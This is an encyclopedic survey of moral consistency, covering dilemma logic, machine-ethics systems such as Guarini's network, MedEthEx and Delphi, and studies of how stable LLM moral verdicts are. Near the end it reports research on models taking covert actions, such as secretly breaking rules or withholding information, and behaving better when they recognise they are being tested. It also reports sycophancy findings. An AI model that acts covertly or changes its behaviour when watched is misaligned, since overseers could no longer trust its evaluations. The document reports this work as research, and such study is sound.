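The same proof works for any act in place of burning the ships, so it implies that Agamemnon ought to do everything. The standard system also has a principle that makes any dilemma a contradiction, which rules out line 1. Removing that principle isn't enough, because the proof doesn't use it. A paraconsistent logic could block line 3.

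Mary's case also leads to a contradiction if we accept both agglomeration and the principle that "ought" implies "can". Agglomeration implies that she ought to be at both the airport and the gym. But she can't be at both, so it is not the case that she ought to be.

Williams rejected agglomeration. He argued that someone in Mary's position thinks she ought to do each thing, not that she ought to do both. Beirlaen objects that we need agglomeration for ordinary reasoning. Suppose Smith ought to fight in the army or do alternative service, but as a pacifist he ought not to fight. It should follow that he ought to do alternative service, but the proof has to combine his two duties first. Beirlaen therefore proposes applying agglomeration only when a person can fulfil both duties together.

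The restricted rule handles both Mary and Smith, but it doesn't solve the case of Agamemnon as described in line 1. By inheritance, if he ought to kill his daughter, then he ought to kill her or burn his ships. He can fulfil both that duty and his duty not to kill her by burning the ships and sparing her. The restricted rule therefore lets us combine the two duties, and it again follows that he ought to burn his ships. The proof that Lisbon is in Norway uses "or" in the same way.

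Beirlaen responds by describing the conflict as Williams did, as a duty to further the expedition and a duty not to kill. Logic alone doesn't make the two duties incompatible, so the last step fails. He suggests that a system built this way might avoid known problems with restricting agglomeration, but he leaves the details for later work.

Others deny that dilemmas exist. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2015) mentions two such views. One is that people in apparent dilemmas may simply not know what they ought to do, and the other is that they ought to fulfil their most important obligation. The second view fits Plato's weapon better than Sophie's choice, though one could say that Sophie's only duty is to save one of her children. Williams thought that the regret people feel afterwards shows that the other duty was real. Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*,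 replies that Williams needs a further step to explain why someone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed.

People can also act well with inconsistent views. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to report his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but his sympathy for Jim stops him. If he had followed his principle, he would have acted worse. Consistency is best defended as a check, because a conflict between a principle and a judgement is a reason to re-examine both.

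### A network trained on killing and letting die

Some researchers have run experiments on whether a machine could learn moral judgements without starting from any principle, which are relevant to moral particularism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* defines the strongest form of this view as the claim that there are no defensible moral principles. Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, suggested that neural networks might explain how people can learn right from wrong without principles.

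Guarini (2013) examined this suggestion with a small network in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*. Every case involves two people, Jack and Jill, one of whom kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases also include motives or consequences. The network reads one phrase at a time and feeds the activity of its 24 hidden units back in as a kind of memory. The target output is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. For example, killing to make money is impermissible, but killing in self-defence and to protect the innocent, which saves many lives, is permissible.

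Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Giving it a target at each stage of a description worked much better than giving it one only at the end.

Some of the cases came from Judith Thomson's argument about abortion. In her example, a person wakes up connected to a violinist who needs their kidneys for nine months and will die if disconnected. Thomson argued that if the person may disconnect the violinist, a woman may end a pregnancy that resulted from rape. Some people reply that disconnecting the violinist only lets him die, whereas abortion kills the fetus. Guarini trained the network to make this distinction. After four training cases of each kind, it classified all 33 new cases of letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and all 33 new cases of killing for that purpose as impermissible.

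The network had no explicit principles, but Guarini argues that it had learned implicit ones. It classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless input and added that someone escaped an imposed burden, it classified the act as permissible. The network therefore seems to count killing against an act and escaping a burden in its favour, and to base its verdict on the balance. Guarini calls such a principle a contributory standard. Other features can outweigh it, so it doesn't entail a verdict by itself, as "killing is always wrong" would.

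The test with "Jack kills Jill" may be weaker evidence than it seems. Guarini says the network never trained directly on such cases, but it was given targets partway through longer descriptions, many of which began the same way.

The network judged killing impermissible in a case resembling a very difficult pregnancy after rape. Yet its internal activity for that case was closer, by a statistical measure of distance, to its activity for permissible cases than to its activity for impermissible ones. According to Guarini, escaping the burden outweighed killing in the first set of weights, but the weights leading to the output reversed the balance.

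Guarini compares this with a person who condemns abortion after rape but permits disconnection from the violinist, and is struck by the similarity between the two cases. In his terms, her judgments aren't logically inconsistent, but they are incoherent if she accepts that the cases are morally similar and can't point to a relevant difference. She could restore coherence by permitting abortion or by condemning disconnection, and moral consistency gives no reason to prefer either. The network couldn't detect this incoherence because it only classified cases. Guarini suggests that a separate process could reason using the similarities between cases that the network represents internally.

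These results count against Dancy's suggestion that networks can do without principles of any kind. However, Guarini chose the cases and the correct answers, so the network may have learned contributory standards because his answers followed them. The experiment doesn't show that all moral judgement depends on such standards.

### Principles learned from cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a machine to learn principles that people could read. Their 2006 system, MedEthEx, gives advice on medical dilemmas. Dyoub and colleagues explain that it uses inductive logic programming to learn rules for when one action "supersedes" another, meaning that the first is ethically preferable.

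In one kind of dilemma, a patient refuses treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try to change the patient's mind. People describe how far each option satisfies or violates duties such as respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good, and label the right choice. The system learned from such cases that the worker should challenge a refusal if the decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause harm or seriously fail to benefit the patient.

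Inductive logic programming looks for rules that, together with the background knowledge, entail every positive example and no negative one. If two moral cases have identical descriptions but opposite verdicts, no rule can fit both. Either one verdict is wrong or the descriptions omit a relevant difference. People can therefore use moral consistency to find where to look for a mistake, but not to decide which judgement to change.

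The learned principle is also much easier to criticize than Guarini's weights. But the Andersons supplied the duties, and the program's logic was built in. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, describes a later system that also began with principles chosen by people. It used machine learning to train a network of weighted concepts on clinical cases.

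### Learning reasons from corrections

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) designed an agent that learns moral reasons while delivering a package across a narrow bridge in a simulation. People sometimes fall into the water and drown unless the agent rescues them, and the agent can also knock people off the bridge.

The agent's moral rules allow exceptions. Under one rule, the agent ought to rescue anyone in the water. Under another, it ought not to push anyone off the bridge. The agent learns these rules through corrections from a "moral judge", such as a group of people affected by the system. If the agent ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to help, and the agent adds the rescue rule. Separate components make the agent act on its obligations by blocking actions that would push someone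 off the bridge and by training a network to carry out rescues.

Dargasz reports that a prototype learned reasons from a judge's corrections and acted on them. The judge in these tests was a rule-based program, and the step from reasons to obligations was hard-coded, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can work out moral reasons for itself. The design does let people correct the agent without writing all its rules beforehand.

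The two rules conflict if the agent can reach a drowning person only by pushing someone else into the water. The judge can teach the agent which rule has priority. Dargasz suggests that an agent arguably reasons soundly if it puts rescue first and pushes the person off the bridge. Many people would disagree, since the person it pushes could also drown. The opposite priority would be just as consistent, so the choice depends entirely on the judge.

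All these systems learn from verdicts that others provide. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that facts about what people do or approve of can't by themselves establish what is right. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned racist language from people on Twitter. Tay would not have been any better if it had imitated those people more consistently.

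Kim, Hooker and Donaldson propose that people supply ethical principles in logical notation, including a version of Kant's. The system would derive a factual claim from each planned action and use machine learning to check whether the claim is true. For the false promise, the claim might be that people could still borrow money this way if everyone in need tried it. This keeps learned facts separate from moral principles, but it does not settle which principles are right. They explain briefly why they find theirs reasonable and refer readers to moral philosophy for a full defence.

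## How consistent and how sound the moral judgements of trained models are

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson objected to systems that learn right and wrong from what people approve of. The best-known such system is Delphi, a language model released in 2021. Later studies tested general-purpose language models, and by 2026 some had measured how often such a model changes its moral verdict on the same case.

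### Delphi

Liwei Jiang and colleagues, in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), trained the model Delphi on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. They took the judgements unchanged from existing datasets, where crowdworkers had supplied them. A user could describe a new situation to Delphi and get a short verdict, such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay".

When the researchers put Delphi online, users found that a few extra words could reverse a verdict. In one widely shared example, Delphi answered that a person should commit genocide if it made everybody happy. This is probably because people usually approve of things that make everybody happy, so the phrase correlated with approval in the training data, much as the number of rules correlated with "true" in SimpleLogic. Delphi also learned each verdict separately, with no penalty for inconsistency between verdicts, and the crowdworkers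 who supplied the training verdicts may have disagreed.

Some of Delphi's apparent contradictions may not have been real. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the project, points out that "should I do my homework?" can be a question about what I want, what would serve my goals or what the rules require. Only the last is an ethical question. The training data also mixed moral judgements with other kinds, such as medical advice. Delphi's short verdicts didn't show which meaning applied, so two answers that seem to clash could both be true if "you should" meant "it would be good for your health" in one and "it is your duty" in the other.

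### The same dilemma told differently

The largest recent measurement is van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and 2025 had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

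Another model then rewrote each post in 11 ways, which fall into three families:

- **Surface edits** removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one.
- **Changes of viewpoint** retold the story in the third person, or in a first-person version without the forum's special vocabulary.
- **Persuasion** added a line in which, for example, the narrator admits doubt or claims that friends agree.

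Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that all preserved the central conflict. The four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts. The table shows how often these differed from each model's usual verdict on the original post. The first column shows how often a model's verdicts differed when it judged the original three times.

| Model | Self-disagreement | Surface edits | Viewpoint | Persuasion |
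|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within the range of the models' ordinary disagreement with themselves when they judge the same post repeatedly. This understates the effect on GPT-4.1, which changed its verdict after 7.3% of surface edits but disagreed with itself on only 3.9% of the original posts. The comparison also makes the edits' effect look smaller than it is, because three repetitions give a model more chances to disagree with itself than a single rewritten post does. Surface edits therefore probably change some verdicts, though not many.

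The effect of viewpoint is much larger than chance variation can explain. But other things changed too. The new first-person version, for instance, asks "Am I at fault?" instead of the forum's usual question. A reader may also reasonably trust a neutral account more than one by a person who wants to be cleared. The 24.3% is therefore good evidence that how a user tells a story affects the verdict, but perhaps only some of those changes violate moral consistency.

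The effect of persuasion is even harder to interpret, because a line added to persuade can also be evidence. In one post, a man asks his girlfriend whether she is sure she wants tea with caffeine, which has often made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was at fault, three of the four blamed him. The researchers had expected the line to help him. Across all the posts, lines of this kind raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

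How the researchers asked for a verdict also affected the answer. On 100 original posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of the verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, changed 22.5%. When the models saw only the post, with no request to judge it, 55.0% of the verdicts differed. Many of these replies gave practical advice and blamed no one, so another model had to sort them into the five verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample of such replies agreed on only 66.1%, so some of the 55.0% difference must come from the sorting.

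Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe these changes in the request as the largest source of instability. Their sample exaggerates the instability because it contained equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts, whereas over half the verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party. Those verdicts were by far the most stable. Rewriting a post changed only 8.9% of them, compared with 50.6% of the verdicts that blamed everyone.

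### "Should" and "should not"

A simpler test is to ask a model whether someone should do something and, separately, whether they should not. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model must agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and, in a separate question, with "He should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun counted either agreeing with the first statement or disagreeing with the second as endorsing the robbery.

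| Models | Agreed with "should" | Disagreed with "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

On this scoring, the small models' support for the action triples when "not" is added. But these models disagreed with "should" 76% of the time and with "should not" 77% of the time, so a simpler reading is that they mostly disagreed with whatever they were shown.

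Someone can disagree with both statements without contradiction if they think an action is permissible but not required. Elkins and Chun acknowledge this, so they had two people read 198 of the responses, including the models' explanations. Only one response called the action merely permissible, which rules out that defence for nearly all of them.

The readers also found that the scoring overstated support for the actions. Of the 102 responses it counted as endorsements, 39 (38.2%) were not endorsements, and 25 of those 39 opposed the action. After this correction, models endorsed the action in about 34% of responses to "should" prompts and 26% of responses to "should not" prompts, so the apparent surge in support with "should not" disappears on average.

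In 13.1% of the responses, the explanation contradicted the model's own answer. For example, a model might disagree that the man should not rob the store and then explain why robbery is wrong. This happened in 31.8% of the small models' responses, 4.5% of the US models' and 3.0% of the Chinese models'. The models had to answer before they explained, which probably made contradictions more common. The small models' result seems to be better evidence that they have trouble with "not", as in Hasan and colleagues' questions about "not correct", than that their moral views are unstable.

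The problem also affected commercial models to some extent. The US models' apparent support for the robbery, for example, rose from 40% to 98% when the statement changed from "should" to "should not". The simple scoring was more reliable for these models than for the small ones, but it still produced errors.

In a companion audit, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), Elkins and Chun tested 23 models on the same kind of dilemma and collected 39,975 decisions. They report that a model's support for an action varied by an average of 52 percentage points with the wording, and that some models supported actions 80% to 97% of the time under negative wordings. These figures are upper limits because they rely on the agree-or-disagree scoring that the human readers found inflated. The 52 points are also the largest gap among four wordings, two of which mention the goal as well, as in "He should save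 his daughter even if it means he must rob the store", so they don't measure the effect of "not" alone.

### A contradiction rate of up to 78%

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for contradictions in the models' reasons as well as their verdicts. For each of four scenarios, they wrote three prompts based on each of three ethical theories: deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by their effect on well-being; and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters answered all 36 prompts. Gemini and human annotators then translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory and permissible. The researchers compared pairs of answers that shared a scenario and theory.

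The 78% comes from one scenario under one theory, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Across all the results, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

In the scenario with the highest rate, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the shops. One prompt describes this lie as a violation of the universal duty to tell the truth and asks, "Is this morally correct?" Another describes telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person, and asks the same question. "This" means lying in the first prompt and telling the truth in the second. The prompts also give different arguments, and a model could reasonably respond to each, so the prompts aren't equivalent even though the facts of the case are the same.

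The scoring is questionable too. In the researchers' example from this scenario, one answer makes the moral correctness of the choice depend on motives and consequences, and the other on weighing honesty against protection from harm and considering long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues count these answers as conflicting because one formula describes a state of affairs and the other an obligation. But the formulas, which have the form "M if and only if B" and "M if and only if it is obligatory that W and E", are logically consistent, because both are true when M, B and the obligation all hold.

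Another of the study's examples is more convincing. In one answer, a model treats sharing a library budget evenly as required, and in another it allows that favouring the busiest branches might be justifiable. Even there, the translation turned hedged English into a strict obligation. The study shows that these models emphasize different considerations when the prompt emphasizes different ones, but its contradiction rates are weak evidence of moral inconsistency.

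### Paraphrases, and the effect of thinking

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model judged 100 scenarios with its reasoning switched off, or set as low as possible, and again with it on. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings with the same meaning. In both modes, every model gave the same yes-or-no verdict on both wordings for at least nine of these ten scenarios.

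These scores fit the earlier results for surface edits, even though they look much better than the ones above. A model that changed 7.5% of its verdicts would be consistent on 9.25 out of ten pairs on average. With so few pairs, each model's true rate could also differ from its score by about 20 percentage points. The test therefore doesn't show that newer models are more consistent. It also didn't include changes of viewpoint.

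Thinking made little difference to consistency across paraphrases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were consistent on all ten pairs without it and nine with it. It may have helped more when only a person's characteristics changed, such as race, religion or occupation. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave differing verdicts in three of ten such groups of scenarios without thinking and one with it. Changing a characteristic comes closer to testing moral consistency than paraphrasing does, provided the characteristic is morally irrelevant, but some of the scenarios varied age or criminal history, which can be relevant.

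Switching thinking on changed 1% to 9% of a model's verdicts, and changed the ethical theory it cited in support 9% to 19% of the time. Average thinking length ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so the models can't be ranked by how much thinking helped them.

Other evidence on reasoning is also mixed. In Elkins and Chun's audit, reasoning reduced the effect of wording on Grok 4.1 by 57%. But the four reasoning models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the request changed, so they were hardly steadier than the other models. Extra reasoning probably helps a model work out what a negated sentence means, as it did for GPT-5.4-mini on CRTBench, but it is less clear why it should settle how much blame each person deserves.

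### Training a model to argue well

All these studies measure consistency, not soundness, and the villain in the previous section was consistent without being sound. Developers might still hope that the two improve together in practice. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (*Consistency Is Not Validity*, 2026) expected that a model that learned to argue better about moral questions would also judge them better.

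The experiment began with a version of Gemma 4 that has about four billion effective parameters. A larger Gemma model extracted dilemmas from four classic novels and wrote each one as a description of the situation, P, and two duties, D1 and D2. The solver Z3 then checked that P can hold with either duty but not with both. This removed dilemmas with an easy compromise and left 156 of the 185 candidates.

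The researchers paired each dilemma with five ethical theories, which gave 780 prompts. For each prompt, training went as follows:

1. **Argue.** The model writes eight answers from the standpoint of the assigned theory.
2. **Judge.** The same model compares all 28 pairs of answers for the quality of their arguments. It sees each pair in both orders, and if its preference changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.
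3. **Score.** A statistical model turns the wins, losses and ties into a strength s for each answer. The formula below gives the chance that answer i beats answer j.
4. **Learn.** Training makes an answer more likely if its score, after a penalty for length, exceeds the average of the other seven. It does this only for the visible answer, not for the reasoning before it.

The formula in step 3 is

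e^sᵢ / (e^sᵢ + ν · e^sⱼ)

where ν is greater than 1 and leaves room for ties. If two answers are equally strong and ν is 2, each wins a third of the time and the rest are ties.

The judge had some skill at picking the argument people preferred. It was shown 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, each in both orders. It chose the same argument both times for about two thirds of the pairs, and in 78.5% of those cases its choice matched people's preference. But the reward did not depend on whether a verdict was right.

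The researchers then tested the model on three existing collections that it had not trained on. The first row below uses 680 ambiguous moral choices, the next three use posts from people seeking advice, and the last uses 709 fables, each with five possible morals. The final column shows the untrained model's results when its prompt included four worked examples.

| | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
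|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Answer is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

Training more than halved the number of verdicts that depended on order and made the model much more direct. But the model was still almost as sycophantic as before, accepted users' framing slightly more often, and understood fables slightly less well. As the last column shows, four examples almost eliminated the effect of order without any training, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of the posts.

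Changes in the model's writing help explain this. It used "must" and "should" much more and "because" less, and the reward favoured "must" and "should" more than any other feature the researchers measured. This happened under all five ethical theories. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise available, the one in the user's prompt, but they did not test this.

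Even the gain in consistency on moral choices did not carry over to arguments. When the trained model went back to judging pairs of arguments, its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9%, so the training had not taught it to ignore order in general.

### What one small model can show

The experiment measured both the stability and the soundness of the same model's verdicts, and only one improved, which shows that the two can change separately. A consistency test can't distinguish a model that reasons well about a dilemma from one that quickly reaches a poor answer and keeps giving it.

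Consistency and soundness are less clearly separated than the title suggests, however. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues count sycophancy as a failure of validity, but they measure it by telling a model about the same conflict from each side. A sycophantic model sides with the narrator both times. If each verdict clears the narrator and blames the other person, the two verdicts are inconsistent. So this result partly shows that one kind of consistency can improve without another. The fables are the best test of soundness because each has an accepted moral, although understanding a fable isn't the same as judging a real dispute.

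The model's score on the fables fell by 3.1 points. The researchers give a range of 1.5 to 4.8, but this accounts only for the choice of fables. They trained each version of the model once, so another run might have produced no drop. A variant that also rewarded the model's hidden reasoning recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training failed to improve the model's judgement than that training made it worse.

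One small model is enough to refute the claim that making verdicts more stable always makes them better, but not to show how often verdicts become more stable without improving, or whether a larger model would learn more from the same training. The main model and its two variants all became less sensitive to order without becoming less sycophantic, so the result is less likely to be due to chance. But all three started from the same model, which judged its own answers. The researchers did not train with a separate judge, so the problem could come from self-judgement rather than from rewarding good arguments.

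The experiment also shows how little logic can settle here. Z3 could show that nobody can fulfil both duties, but not which duty matters more, because the formulas treated both as absolute. In Plato's example of the borrowed weapon, Z3 would find a conflict between returning the weapon and protecting people, though almost everyone agrees that it should not be returned.

### Conflicts in the written principles

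Besides examples and rewards, several developers use a published specification in training, which sets out how their models should behave. If the specification's principles conflict, a model can't follow all of them in every case, however well it reasons.

Zhang and colleagues tested model specifications for conflicts between principles in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They generated over 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values and compared the responses of twelve leading models. They found principles that contradict each other, are ambiguous, or are too general to determine which of two responses is better. In scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, responses violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as in other scenarios.

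Disagreement between models is a useful warning sign because it can be detected without knowing the right answer. If two models trained on the same specification respond differently, either one has broken it or it allows both responses. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that Zhang and colleagues found the problems even among models trained on the same specification. But disagreement doesn't show which explanation is right, and models could agree on a bad answer. Some of the rise in violations may come from harder scenarios.

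Many of these conflicts are probably like Mary's two promises. "Help the user" and "prevent harm" are consistent by Ruth Barcan Marcus's definition, but they clash when a particular user asks for something dangerous. A developer can rank the principles or add exceptions, but either way has to decide which value should give way. According to *Mind the Gap*, when the document leaves this open, the people who label responses and the training method determine it instead.

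### Training models to reason from principles

In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, a model learns to reason from the text of a specification before it answers. It first writes answers with the relevant principles in its prompt, and another model selects the good ones. It then trains on those answers with the principles removed from the prompt, so that it has to recall them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a judge with access to the principles rates highly. OpenAI reported that its models became better at refusing harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. A 2026 version by Jin and colleagues, cited by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, adds precedents to the written rules.

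In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, used the method to train models on principles that forbid covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested. The researchers found that this recognition itself reduced covert actions, so the true improvement may be smaller.

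This is the best evidence so far that reasoning from written principles can change what a model does. It doesn't show that a model can find sound principles for itself, because people wrote the principles and the judge that graded the answers had read them. The method also can't remove a conflict between two principles, so a model that reasons carefully from both could justify either response, and its written reasoning might make the choice look better founded than it is.

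### Conduct

A model could condemn an act when asked about it and still commit it during a task, and a test of verdicts alone would not detect this. Elkins and Chun asked models to judge proposals, not to carry out instructions, and they leave open whether a model whose stance changes with the wording would also be worse at obeying a rule.
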